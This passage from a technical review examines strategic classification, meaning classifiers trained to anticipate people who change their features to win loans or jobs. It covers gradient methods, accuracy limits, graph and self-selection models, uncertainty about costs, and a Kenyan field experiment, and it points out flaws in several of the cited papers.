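The three researchers write that the total derivative "consistently achieves higher strategic accuracy", but it was best on six of the nine datasets, tied with the blind baseline on Statlog, and came last on HR analytics. On Mobile c36 it was 21.5 points behind the same method without the indirect derivative, by far the largest gap between those two methods on any dataset. Adding the indirect derivative lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 points over all nine datasets, but raised it by an average of 1.7 points when Mobile c36 is excluded.

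Several of the wins are also too small to distinguish from noise. Geary, Gao and Gouk describe their error bars as 95% intervals, but the numbers match one standard error. The credit-card data cover 30,000 people, so the test set has 6,000, and an accuracy of 82.5% on 6,000 people has a standard error of 0.49 points, which is the figure they print. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide. With intervals that wide, the wins on bank churn (4.2 points over the next best method) and Give Me Some Credit (3.0) are clear, the one on Houses (0.9) is borderline, and those on credit-card default, Employee and water quality are within the noise. The error bars also leave out variation between training runs, since each figure appears to come from a single trained network.

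The comparison between the last two columns may not isolate the effect of the indirect derivative either. The appendix describes using 1,000 solver steps per batch to compute responses, but "aggressively" capping the number when training needs the derivative. If the cap applied only to the last method, the two methods also differed in how accurately the learner solved the agents' problem.

Training against people's responses can also place a greater burden on them. In the 2025 paper, Geary and colleagues trained networks on Give Me Some Credit using only the direct derivative. Training against the Lagrangian response raised strategic accuracy from 50.0% to 54.3%, but accuracy on unchanged features fell from 73.6% to 62.5%. The share of people who had to change their features to be accepted, and were able to, rose from 61.2% to 69.6%.

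### Where does the training signal come from?

As with a linear rule, the direct and indirect derivatives should cancel for anyone who moves, because the acceptance condition holds their score at γ. With an exact solution, only people who don't move would contribute to the gradient, and the learner would still miss the boundary term.

Yet training on the total derivative produced different classifiers from training on the direct one, and on some datasets they were better. Part of the difference is expected, because the direct derivative pushes on people at the boundary and the exact total derivative does not. But the appendix also suggests that the cancellation is incomplete, for two reasons. The argument below is deduced from the method as Geary, Gao and Gouk describe it, and none of their experiments tests it.

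One reason is the cap on solver steps. A person whose search ends too early may be past the target score, so their score is not fixed at γ. Otherwise they are short of it, and the check returns them to their original features, where they contribute an ordinary gradient as if the target had been out of reach.

The other is how the learner solves the linear system. Geary, Gao and Gouk use a truncated Neumann series, the sum of the first few terms of the series for H⁻¹ described earlier. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, had used it to tune settings of neural networks, where inverting the matrix exactly was infeasible. In their problems the direct derivative is often zero, so the gradient is the indirect derivative alone, and an approximate inverse gives an approximate gradient. In strategic classification the two derivatives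 should cancel, so the computed gradient is just the error from truncating the series.

Suppose an applicant with one feature starts 1 below the threshold and moves up to it, with a weight of 1 and e = 1. Raising the threshold by one unit lowers the score by 1 directly, and the applicant's movement should raise it by 1 again. With a step size of 0.5, the truncated series gives:

| Terms in the series | Estimated movement | Total derivative of the score |
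|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.42 | +0.42 |
| 8 | 1.32 | +0.32 |
| many | 1 | 0 |

With two or three terms, the learner gets a weakened form of the direct derivative, but with six or eight the gradient points the opposite way. The series oscillates because the matrix includes a row for the acceptance condition. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a standard condition for convergence, which a small step size meets when the inner problem has no constraints and curves upwards. With the acceptance row included, no step size meets that condition in this example, although the series does converge. The appendix gives neither the number of terms nor the step size, so the strength and even the sign of the leftover signal are unknown. This could explain why the same method gains 4 points on one dataset and loses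 21 on another. Repeating the training with exact solutions and different numbers of terms would show whether it does.

A learner can also avoid the cancellation by applying the loss to the highest score each person could reach within their budget, as the strategic hinge does. For a network, this means finding the point within distance r of x where h is highest and using the score there. The sign of that score gives the decision the person will receive, and the score isn't fixed at γ. By Danskin's theorem, its derivative is ∂h/∂θ with the point held fixed, so the learner doesn't have to solve a linear system. Finding the highest score is still a non-concave problem, so the search can stop at a local peak.

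The cancellation also depends on people finding the boundary exactly. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) assumes instead that people who face a complicated rule know only the value and slope of the score at their own features. Suppose a bank scores applicants by z² − 4 and accepts anyone who scores at least 0. An applicant at z = 1 sees a score of −3 and a slope of 2, calculates that z must rise by 1.5, and moves to 2.5, past the true boundary at 2. If the bank raises the 4 to 4.1, the applicant moves to 2.55 and the final score rises from 2.25 to 2.40, so the total derivative is no longer zero. The response also has a formula again, because the applicant treats the rule as linear.

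### Limits that no training method can remove

Better optimisation cannot produce every possible effective classifier. Anyone within reach r of a point the original classifier accepts can move there, so the effective classifier accepts exactly the points within r of one the original accepts. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld worked out how this changes the boundary, assuming that reach is measured in straight-line distance.

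If the bank accepts a disc of radius 0.5 and the reach is 1, the effective classifier accepts a disc of radius 1.5. If the bank rejects a disc of radius 3 and accepts everything outside it, the effective rejected disc has radius 2. The general rule uses the curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary at a point, with a plus sign if the boundary curves around the accepted side and a minus sign if it curves around the rejected side. The effective boundary has curvature

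κ / (1 + rκ)

A flat published boundary gives a flat effective boundary. Where the published boundary curves around the accepted side, the effective boundary is less curved, and its curvature never exceeds 1/r. Where the published boundary curves around the rejected side, the effective boundary is more sharply curved, but any part of the published boundary with κ below −1/r has no effect. For example, when the reach is 1, a rejected disc of radius 0.8 disappears from the effective classifier because everyone inside it can get out.

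Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, have boundaries made of flat pieces that meet at corners. Where the accepted region has an outward corner, everybody in a wedge beyond it moves to the corner, and the effective boundary there is an arc of radius r. These people are not rare, and the formula for the indirect derivative does not cover them, because it needs the slope of the score where they land and the score has more than one slope at a corner.

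Some effective classifiers are therefore impossible. No published rule can produce an accepted region that fits inside a ball of radius r, a strip of acceptance that is too narrow, a boundary that curves too sharply around the accepted side, or an outward corner made of flat pieces. Neural networks are called universal approximators because a large enough one can come as close as desired to any reasonable boundary, but they lose this property once people respond. For example, no network of any size can come close to accepting only a ball of radius 0.9r.

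Applicants' responses can greatly reduce the best accuracy any classifier can achieve. Suppose there is one creditworthy applicant at 5 and two future defaulters at 4.9 and 5.1, all with a reach of 1. Without responses, a bank could accept only 5 and classify all three correctly. With responses, if the applicant at 5 can get to an accepted point above 5, so can the defaulter at 5.1. If the point is below 5, the defaulter at 4.9 can get to it, and if it is exactly 5, both can. Accepting the creditworthy applicant therefore means accepting at least one defaulter, so the bank can do no better than reject all three and be right about two. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld extend this example to any number of features. They also show that if applicants are at whole numbers with alternating labels and have a reach of r, strategic accuracy is at most 0.5 + 1/⌊2r + 1⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.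 This is 70% for a reach of 2 and about 55% for a reach of 10.

Those populations are built to be difficult. For more ordinary ones, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld drew 25 people from each of two normal groups in two dimensions and computed the highest strategic accuracy any classifier could reach. This maximum was close to 100% when the groups were far apart. It fell as they moved together, and fell further when people had a larger reach. It stayed well above the accuracy of the best linear rule, so curved boundaries are useful even when people respond. The 100% benchmark is generous, because an unrestricted classifier that nobody responds to can reach it by memorising the 50 random points, which is little evidence of its accuracy on new people.

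People's responses can also change how much data the learner needs. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A family is learnable from a limited amount of data if this number is finite. For linear rules, it stays the same after people respond. For other families, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld found that it can grow or shrink, even from infinity to zero. They conjectured that a learnable family stays learnable when the cost of moving is given by a norm.

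*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample on a line. In a simple version, each classifier accepts a few isolated points. The classifier for a set of whole numbers such as {1, 3} accepts 1.101 and 3.101, where the decimals encode the set. No two classifiers accept the same point, so the family's VC dimension is 1. With a reach of 1/3, the person at 1⅓ can get to 1.101 and the person at 3⅓ can get to 3.101, but the person at 2⅓ cannot get to either. After people respond, the family can therefore label the people at 1⅓, 2⅓, 3⅓ and so on in every possible way. In a more elaborate version, the VC dimension after responses is infinite for every reach above zero.

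Such families depend on encoding information in decimals, which ordinary networks don't do. Filmus and colleagues prove that the classifiers remain learnable if they and the costs can be described with arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, which covers networks with common activation functions. When arithmetic and comparisons are enough, as with ReLU units and straight-line distance, their bound on the VC dimension grows with the number of features times the square of the number of parameters. With ten input features, the network in the accuracy experiments would have about 18,000 parameters, so the bound is in the billions. It shows that learning is possible in principle but gives no useful guarantee for a bank with 30,000 customers.

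## Which richer kinds of response can be differentiated?

The methods so far assume that agents respond independently, that everyone takes part, and that changing a feature does not change the true label. Researchers have dropped each of these assumptions and still trained the classifier with gradients.

### Agents linked in a graph

Lenddo, a credit-scoring company that works mainly in developing countries, uses applicants' social connections to score people who have no reliable financial records. One applicant's features can then affect another's loan. Eilat, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Classification with Graph Neural Networks*, studied this with a graph neural network, a classifier that mixes each person's features with those of their neighbours before scoring them. In their linear version the score of person i is

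w · [(1 − α)xᵢ + αx̄ᵢ] + b

where x̄ᵢ is a weighted average of the neighbours' features and α is the influence of the graph. A person who moves a distance r shifts their own mix by only (1 − α)r, but benefits for free when their neighbours move.

A person's best response now depends on what their neighbours do. Eilat and colleagues therefore assume that people respond in rounds, each reacting to the others' features from the end of the previous round. They prove that nobody moves more than once, so the process ends after at most as many rounds as there are people.

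Suppose a bank accepts scores of zero or more, α is ½ and everyone has a reach of 1. Applicant A has no neighbours, B's score is the average of B's and A's features, and C's is the average of C's and B's.

| Applicant | Original feature | Move needed at the start | Round in which they move | Move needed then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | −0.6 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| C | −0.5 | 1.1 | 3 | 0.5 |

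A learner that models a single round predicts that only A will get a loan. In other graphs, some people are accepted without moving, because a neighbour's move puts them over the boundary.

Within a round, a rejected person who moves goes to

x′ = x − [score / ((1 − α)‖w‖²)] w

which has a derivative. The decision whether to move is a jump, so Eilat and colleagues multiply the move by an S-shaped function of the budget minus the cost. Each round becomes one layer of a network, and training differentiates through the whole stack. This is unrolling, applied to the agents' own rounds instead of a solver's steps. The derivative includes knock-on effects. If the bank raises its threshold by 0.1, C would have to move 0.2 further if B stood still, but B also moves up by 0.1, so C needs only 0.1.

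The smoothing errors add up over the layers. Eilat and colleagues used a temperature of 0.05 and a budget of 2. A person whose move would cost 2.1 should stay put, but with these settings the modelled person covers 12% of the distance in one layer, 32% in three and 72% in ten.

In a synthetic test with two normal groups centred at −1 and +1, the graph helped when nobody responded, and an influence of about 0.7 was best. When people responded to a classifier that ignored their responses, accuracy was lowest at about the same influence. At an influence of 0.9, training with one layer instead of four reduced accuracy by about 11%.

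The larger tests used three citation networks, in which each node is a scientific paper and the labels are topics merged into two classes. The reach was 0.25, and the learner used three layers:

| Accuracy, % | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline, nobody responds | 88.0 | 77.1 | 91.3 |
| Blind baseline, after responses | 52.6 | 61.1 | 19.0 |
| Response layers, after responses | 77.5 | 75.2 | 82.4 |

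The layers recovered 71% of the lost accuracy on Cora and 88% on each of the other datasets, although the simulated responses took 7 to 11 rounds to settle. Scientific papers don't change their features to get a better label, so the results show that the optimisation works on real graphs, but not whether borrowers would respond in rounds like these.

### Agents who get in each other's way

In a graph, other people's moves help. They can also do harm. If every parent buys books to impress an admissions office, books become expensive, and if many students claim to be top of their class, the university may start checking. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, give agent i the payoff

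g · (w·xᵢ′) − a‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖² − (total harm from the other agents)

Here g is the gain per unit of score and a sets the cost of moving. Agents gain from a higher score regardless of the decision, so their payoff has no jump.

The agents reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of moves in which nobody would do better by changing only their own. A game can have several equilibria, and then the learner does not know which data to expect. Hossain and colleagues prove that there is exactly one under three conditions:

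- The cost is squared distance.
- The harm between any two agents is the same for both.
- The total harm to each agent is a smooth, convex function of everybody's moves.

The proof uses a function called the potential, which is the agents' total gains minus their total costs and minus the harm between each pair, counted once. When one agent changes their features, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Under the three conditions, the potential is strictly concave, so it has one maximum, which is the equilibrium. The learner can then find everyone's response by solving one convex problem.

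Implicit differentiation of that problem gives the loss gradient. With k agents, equilibrium features xᵢ\*, and ℓᵢ′ for the slope of the loss in agent i's score, it is

dL/dw = (1/k) Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ · (xᵢ\* + Jᵢᵀw)

The xᵢ\* part is the direct derivative. The other part is indirect and uses Jᵢ, which contains the derivatives of agent i's equilibrium features with respect to w. These derivatives exist except possibly where a feature is at a limit of its permitted range and the multiplier for that limit is zero. The formula for J in the appendix is missing a minus sign, but the experiments computed their derivatives with CVXPYLayers instead.

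The earlier worked example shows why the learner has to differentiate the equilibrium as a whole. There, an agent facing a weight θ moved by m = θ/4. Now let two agents move by m₁ and m₂, and let each suffer a harm of ½(m₁ + m₂)². Agent 1's condition is θ − 4m₁ − (m₁ + m₂) = 0, and agent 2's is the same with the numbers swapped, so both move by θ/6. If agent 2 stood still, agent 1's move would change by 1/5 per unit of θ, but agent 2 responds too and the true rate is 1/6. The learner's loss is θ²/2 − z′θ as before, with a mean starting feature of 1:

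| What the learner does | Weight θ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the harm between agents | 2 | −0.667 |
| Retrains, using only the direct derivative | 1.20 | −0.720 |
| Differentiates each response with the other agent held still | 1.58 | −0.748 |
| Differentiates the whole equilibrium | 1.50 | −0.750 |

In this example, a learner does worse by ignoring the harm than by ignoring the indirect derivative, because ignoring the harm makes it overestimate how far agents move.

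Hossain and colleagues also allow some harms that are not convex, provided that the sum of cost and harm is convex. One is congestion, where harm grows as agents' reported features become more alike. They claim that the equilibrium is unique whenever the strength of this harm, h, is below a/√2, or about 0.71a. That bound comes from a sign error in a second derivative, and with two agents h has to be below a/2 for the equilibrium to be unique. At h = 0.6a, two identical agents have three equilibria. In one they make the same move, and in the other two one agent moves 0.21 further than that while the other moves 0.21 less.

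The experiments used synthetic data, and their results appear only as plots of the loss. Training on equilibrium features gave a lower loss than training on honest features in nearly all settings. It also gave a lower loss than a learner that counted the agents' costs but not the harm, and the gap widened as costs and harm grew. The harm function has a kink where an agent does not move while others do, so the smoothness condition fails for such agents.

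### People who choose whether to apply

A classifier can also change who is in the data. In *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024), a firm uses a classifier to screen job candidates, who choose whether to apply but do not change their features. Those who pass take an accurate test, which costs them c, and the firm hires the qualified ones. A job is worth 1. Candidates don't know whether the classifier would pass them, but the firm publishes the classifier's precision for each group, which is the share of the people it passes in that group who are qualified. Someone who passes can expect a payoff of precision minus c, so a group applies if its precision is at least c.

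The learner wants a low average loss among applicants. Let aᵢ be 1 if person i applies and 0 otherwise, let A be the number of applicants and let L be their average loss. If aᵢ had a derivative, the gradient of L would be

(1/A) Σᵢ [ aᵢ · dℓᵢ/dθ + (ℓᵢ − L) · daᵢ/dθ ]

The second term, the indirect derivative, pushes the learner to attract groups whose loss is below average and to keep the others away.

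The true aᵢ jumps when a group's precision crosses the cost c. Horowitz and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth weight that compares the odds of the precision with the odds of the cost. With c = 0.7 and a steepness of 5, a group with a precision of 0.65 gets a weight of 0.24, and one with a precision of 0.75 gets 0.78.

Precision is a ratio of counts, so it jumps too. Horowitz and colleagues estimate it with soft predictions ỹ between 0 and 1 in place of the hard decisions ŷ, but this creates a bias. Suppose the classifier passes 10 people in a group of 100, and 8 of them are qualified. Their soft predictions are 0.8 for the qualified and 0.6 for the other two, and the 90 people who fail, none of them qualified, have 0.05 each. The true precision is 0.8, but the soft estimate is 0.53, so the learner would wrongly expect the group to stay away. The remedy is to subtract from the denominator

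B = (1/c) Σᵢ (yᵢ − c)(ŷᵢ − ỹᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 for a qualified person and 0 otherwise. The estimate becomes 0.83. With this correction it is above c exactly when the true precision is, as long as the denominator stays positive.

The correction reintroduces the hard decisions, so Horowitz and colleagues hold them fixed at their values from the previous iteration. The soft predictions inside B must also be held fixed. If the software differentiated them, they would cancel the soft predictions outside B, and the gradient would be zero for a group whose precision equals c, where the gradient matters most.

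The experiments use linear classifiers on two public datasets, with simulated decisions to apply. The groups are races in the Adult data and occupations in the Bank data. The table shows the results for c = 0.7. Accuracy is measured only on the people who apply.

| Method | Adult, accuracy % | Groups applying, of 4 | Bank, accuracy % | Groups applying, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores self-selection | 85.2 | 3.0 | 80.9 | 5.4 |
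| Adjusts the threshold afterwards | 87.4 | 2.1 | 90.0 | 1.5 |
| Differentiates participation | 91.1 | 1.1 | 90.1 | 1.8 |
| Same, without the group as a feature | 86.0 | 2.5 | 87.9 | 6.7 |
| Same, with similar pass rates across groups | 83.6 | 2.9 | 87.3 | 0.9 |

The ordinary classifier sometimes attracted no applicants, and on the Bank data at c = 0.8 it never attracted any. Differentiating through participation gave the highest accuracy in every setting. It was more accurate than adjusting the threshold alone by 3.7 points on Adult at c = 0.7 and by 2.3 points on Bank at c = 0.8, but in the other two settings the difference was within the noise.

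Much of the gain comes from discouraging people from applying. On the Adult data, an average of only 1.1 of the four racial groups applied. Horowitz and colleagues prove that if the share of qualified people is below c in every group, the best linear classifier leads just one group to apply. Requiring equal pass rates limits the classifier's control over who applies, because groups then apply in order of their share of qualified people, whatever the classifier. A government could subsidise the test for groups low in that order. On Adult, requiring equal pass rates lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

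### Changes that truly improve people

*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) dropped the assumption that a person's true outcome stays the same when their features change. Shrivastava and colleagues built a gradient method for a case where the outcome can change. Their agents raise only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Each agent's label is then redrawn using η(x), the probability that a person with features x is qualified. The learner estimates η from data collected before it deploys the classifier.

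An unqualified person who moves from x to x\* becomes qualified with probability

π = (η(x\*) − η(x)) / (1 − η(x))

If the move raises η from 30% to 76%, π is 0.66. Write q for the probability that a person is qualified after responding, which is 1 for those who already were and π for the rest. The training loss is the strategic hinge averaged over the two possible labels:

q · max(0, 1 − M) + (1 − q) · max(0, 1 + M)

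Here M is the shifted score from the strategic hinge. Unlike that hinge, this loss requires computing the person's response, because π depends on the point they move to.

During the backward pass, the software holds fixed both the choice of feature and whether the person moves. Fixing whether they move omits no boundary term from the gradient, because the loss doesn't jump when someone gives up. A person at the limit of their reach has M = 0, so both hinge terms equal 1 and the loss is 1 whatever q is.

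Holding the feature fixed is a bigger problem. Suppose a bank puts weights of 3.99 and 4 on two features that are equally easy to change. An unqualified applicant has η = 30%, is 2 points short of acceptance and could gain up to 4. They raise the second feature by 0.5. If that feature has little to do with repayment, η might rise only to 41%, and the loss is 2.5. Once the first weight passes 4, the same applicant raises the first feature by 0.5 instead. If that feature matters more to repayment, η might rise to 76%, and the loss drops to 1.0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this drop. Shrivastava and colleagues keep the version of the model with the lowest validation loss, which protects against jumps that raise the loss but does not help the learner find jumps that lower it.

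They compared the method with an ordinary support vector machine and the strategic hinge. The table shows the error, in percent, after people have responded and their labels have changed:

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Strategic hinge | Improvement-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 62.4 | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 38.9 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| Law School | 5.3 | 30.1 | 4.7 |
| ACS Income | 40.6 | 19.5 | 6.4 |
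| Synthetic | 36.6 | 21.1 | 6.3 |

On ACS Income, 2,640 people moved in response to the improvement-aware classifier, and 2,310 of them became qualified. With the strategic hinge, 794 moved and 725 of them became qualified. These improvements are simulated. Shrivastava and colleagues modelled the outcomes with a logistic regression, the kind of model their method assumes, and used only features that increase with qualification.

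The method treats every such correlation as a cause. In Hardt and colleagues' example of school admissions, a learner that relied on this assumption would encourage parents to buy books that go unread.

When the outcome law is hard to estimate, Shrivastava and colleagues recommend the classifier that would be best if labels never changed. They prove that, under their assumptions, its error after improvement is never higher than that of the classifier that ignores responses. It can also come close to the best classifier. In the population with two normal groups and a reach of 1, if moving truly changed people's chances of repaying, the recommended threshold of 1 would give 88.1% accuracy. The threshold of 0, which ignores responses, would give 79.0%, and the best threshold, about 0.84, would give 88.4%.

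### Have any of these been tested on real behaviour?

None of the four teams tested their method on real responses. The features often came from real data, as did the graph in one case, but a formula or a solver produced every move, application and improved label. The test agents also behaved as the learner's model assumed, apart from the smoothing. That model has to be simple in all four cases, with a linear score and a response that the learner can compute directly or by solving one concave problem. The gradients are useful only if the learner also has the right costs, the right graph or harm function, and the right outcome law.

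## What if the learner is wrong about the cost of changing features?

An exact gradient still leads to a poor classifier if it comes from a wrong model of how people respond. In the population with two normal groups, every applicant has a reach of 1, and a threshold of 1 gives the bank 84.1% accuracy. A bank that believes the reach is 2 will learn a threshold of 2 and get 73.9%. It would get the same accuracy with a threshold of 0, which it would learn if it assumed that nobody responds.

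A bank that can tolerate a few bad rounds can deploy a classifier, watch what people do and correct its model. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study learners who get only one attempt. A financial regulator may be unable to change its rule repeatedly, and in environmental conservation a single bad round could do great harm. The learner knows that people respond optimally and that cost grows with distance, but it does not know the cost matrix, which sets how hard each feature is to change.

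### A population on which a wrong guess fails

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any two different cost matrices, there is a population on which a linear classifier can be perfect under either cost, but no classifier is perfect under both.

Suppose a bank scores applicants by 3x₁ + 4x₂, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and the cost of changing features equals the distance moved. If both features are equally hard to change, an applicant can raise their score by up to 5. If the second feature is twice as hard to change, they can raise it by up to 3.6. Suppose also that every defaulter has an original score of 19.5 and every repayer has 20.5. With equal costs, defaulters can reach 24.5 and repayers 25.5, so the bank needs a threshold between those scores. With the harder second feature, they can reach only 23.1 and 24.1, so the bank needs a lower threshold, between those two scores.

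| What the bank assumes | Threshold | If the features are equally hard | If the second is twice as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | 25 | no errors | rejects every repayer |
| Second twice as hard | 23.6 | accepts every defaulter | no errors |

If 10% of applicants are repayers, the wrong assumption leads to an error of 10% in the first row and 90% in the second. If half are repayers, the error is 50% in both rows, no better than guessing.

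Part 2 of the theorem contains a misprint. It gives an error of 1 − ε "under c₂", where ε is the share of repayers, for a classifier that has no error under c₂. The proof shows that the last c₂ should be c₁, the cost that lets people raise their scores further. Under c₁, defaulters move further than the learner expected, and the classifier accepts them all.

A cautious bank might prepare for the most gaming by assuming that features are easy to change. The first row of the table shows how this can fail. The strict threshold keeps out defaulters, but repayers also have to change their features to be accepted, and they can't change them enough.

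The theorem is weaker evidence about ordinary populations, because the population in the proof is chosen after the costs are fixed. For the bank to fail, the two groups must be closer together than the error in the predicted rise in scores, which is 1.4 in the example. If the second feature were 1% harder to change than the bank assumed, the bank's prediction would be off by 0.03, and a threshold of 25 would still classify everyone correctly. The bank would then fail only if the groups were within about 0.03 of each other. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for every population, but small errors in the costs need not do much harm in most populations.

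### Normal groups

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also analyse two equally large groups that follow normal distributions centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ in every direction. Let m be the length of μ, and let δ be the distance by which the bank misplaces its boundary:

δ = r · | ‖μ‖\* under the assumed cost − ‖μ‖\* under the true cost | / m

where ‖μ‖\* is the dual norm of μ. The wrong cost then adds this much to the error rate:

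Φ(m/σ) − ½[Φ((m − δ)/σ) + Φ((m + δ)/σ)]

With m, σ and the true reach all equal to 1, overestimating the reach by 10% adds 0.1 percentage points to the error. Overestimating it by 50% adds 2.9 points, and doubling it adds 10.2. The 10% overestimate adds so little because the error curve is flat around the best threshold.

The danger is greater when there are many features. Suppose the groups are a distance of 1 from the boundary, d features are equally predictive, and σ is 1/√d. Suppose also that each feature is easier to change than the last, with one unit of the kth costing 1/√k, and that the bank underestimates every cost by 5%. With 100 features, applicants can move the equivalent of 7.1 towards the boundary. The bank overestimates this by 0.37, and its accuracy stays close to 100%. With 1,000 features, they can move 22.4, and the bank overestimates this by 1.18. Because this error is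 larger than the repayers' distance from the boundary, the bank rejects nearly all of them and its accuracy falls to 50%.

Errors about the cost of the easiest features to change do the most damage, because the dual norm depends on the inverse of the cost. If someone has a gain of 1 and the true cost is 0.1 per unit, they can move 10 units, but a bank that assumes a cost of 0.05 expects 20. If the true cost is 10 and the bank assumes 5, the expected movement rises only from 0.1 to 0.2.

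### Training against the worst plausible cost

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy is for the learner to specify a set of plausible costs, such as a range for each feature, and to choose the classifier that does best under the worst of them:

minimise over w and b the maximum, over plausible costs c, of the average strategic hinge loss under c

To find the inner maximum, the learner only has to compare the losses at the lowest and highest plausible costs. The cost affects the strategic hinge only through the dual norm of w. As this norm rises, people can raise their scores further, so the loss on repayers falls and the loss on defaulters rises. Each example's loss is convex in the dual norm, so the average loss is too, and a convex function on an interval is always highest at one end. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's algorithm sorts the training examples by the points at which their losses change slope,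 then checks each point in turn, but this sorting is unnecessary.

The strategic hinge needs the dual-norm penalty, λr‖w‖\*, to be convex in w. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld put the penalty inside the maximum, so each cost has its own penalty. The worst-case loss is then convex too, so gradient descent can find the global minimum. At each step the learner finds the worst cost, holds it fixed and differentiates the loss, as Danskin's theorem allows. After T steps the worst-case training loss is within a constant times 1/√T of the best possible, so halving this bound takes four times as many steps. When the cost is based on straight-line distance, the rate does not depend on the number of features.

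When the learner sees only one batch of data at a time, the worst cost for the batch may not be the worst for the population. A second algorithm therefore keeps a list of costs with a weight on each, raises the weights of those that produce high losses, and updates the classifier on the weighted average. It converges at the same rate apart from logarithmic factors.

The penalty also weakens the method. When λ is at least the share of repayers, which guarantees convexity, the penalty grows with the dual norm at least as fast as the repayers' losses fall, so the total never decreases as the cost of changing features falls. The worst case is therefore always the lowest plausible cost, and the problem reduces to ordinary training against that single cost, the cautious guess that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn against.

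The two normal groups show what this can cost. Suppose the bank knows only that the reach is between 0.5 and 1.5:

| How the bank chooses | Threshold | Accuracy if reach is 0.5 | Accuracy if reach is 1 | Accuracy if reach is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-case error rate | 1 | 81.2% | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| Worst-case hinge with the penalty | 1.5 | 73.9% | 81.2% | 84.1% |

With a smaller λ, either end of the range can be the worst case, but the learner loses the guarantee of convexity. If the reach in this example could be 2 or more, even the smallest penalty that guarantees convexity would shrink the weight to zero, and the bank would make the same decision about everyone.

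A learner can still use the worst-case calculation to check any classifier, however it was trained. The two extreme costs are enough to compute the classifier's highest hinge loss, excluding the penalty, and the generalisation bound converts that loss into a limit on its error under every plausible cost. The limit holds only if the true cost is in the set of plausible costs. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that the guarantee weakens gradually as the true cost moves outside the set, but they leave the proof to future work.

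They ran no experiments, and their only numerical results are curves computed from the formula for normal groups. Levanon and Rosenfeld's earlier test on synthetic data with two features is therefore the main evidence that worst-case training works. A learner that assumed the wrong cost got 74% accuracy, one that trained against a range of costs got 91%, and one that knew the true cost got about 100%. Training against the range thus recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy.

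### When agents misjudge the classifier

Applicants can also be wrong about the classifier. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that keeps its classifier secret while applicants try to learn it for themselves. The paper defines the price of opacity as the difference in the learner's error between hiding the classifier and publishing it, and gives conditions under which hiding it increases the error.

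A small mistake by applicants can greatly reduce the bank's accuracy. In the population with two normal groups, the bank's threshold of 1 works well only if repayers with original features between 0 and 1 move up to it. If everybody believes that the threshold is 0.8, the people who move stop there and the bank rejects them, so its accuracy falls from 84.1% to 73.9%. Any shared underestimate, however small, has the same effect. If everybody believes that the threshold is 1.2, people move slightly too far, a few give up, and accuracy is 83.7%. The noisy response model assumes that each person errs independently, but people who learn about a classifier from the same website or adviser may all make the same mistake.

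People can also misjudge which features matter. If the weights are 3 and 4, an applicant who believes only the first feature counts can raise their score by at most 3 instead of 5. To the bank, they look like someone who finds features harder to change, so a wider range of plausible costs would cover them. It would not cover the applicants who stop at 0.8, since their costs would have allowed them to go further.

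In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) considered agents who can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. They found that hiding the classifier can leave the decision-maker worse off.

Few studies have observed how people respond to a classifier. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites two papers from 2025 as evidence that people's behaviour differs substantially from the rational model. In one, Ebrahimi and colleagues combined user studies with a model of people who misperceive a classifier's weights, and concluded that such people can leave the firm better or worse off than rational people would. *How Strategic Agents Respond* compares the standard models with responses generated by language models, which is less direct evidence about people.

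### The field experiment in Kenya

The best evidence comes from the Kenyan phone app. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a later version of that study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured the costs before deploying any classifier. Each week the app offered randomly chosen participants a payment for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The researchers inferred how hard each behaviour was to change from how much people changed it.

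Texts were the easiest to manipulate. The estimated cost coefficient was about 14 times as high for making a call as for sending a text. Complex measures, such as the variation in the length of calls, were harder to change than simple averages. The 2020 version of *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* estimated that a person at the 90th percentile of ability found gaming 2.5 times as easy as one at the 10th. Responses grew roughly in proportion to the payment, as a quadratic cost predicts, although people reacted less to penalties than to rewards.

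In the last weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned them either a standard rule or one trained to anticipate manipulation, and showed some of them the formula. Showing the formula reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 points) and that of the rules trained to anticipate manipulation by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). Anticipating manipulation therefore removed 59% of the performance loss from showing the formula, but the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 96%.

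The participants responded to real money, but the setting differs from a loan decision. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they paid participants an amount that rose steadily with the predicted score. Nobody had to pass a threshold, and the response had no jump. According to the 2026 online appendix by Björkegren and colleagues, the researchers also favoured outcomes for which the two rules differed enough, so the benefit may be smaller for a typical outcome.

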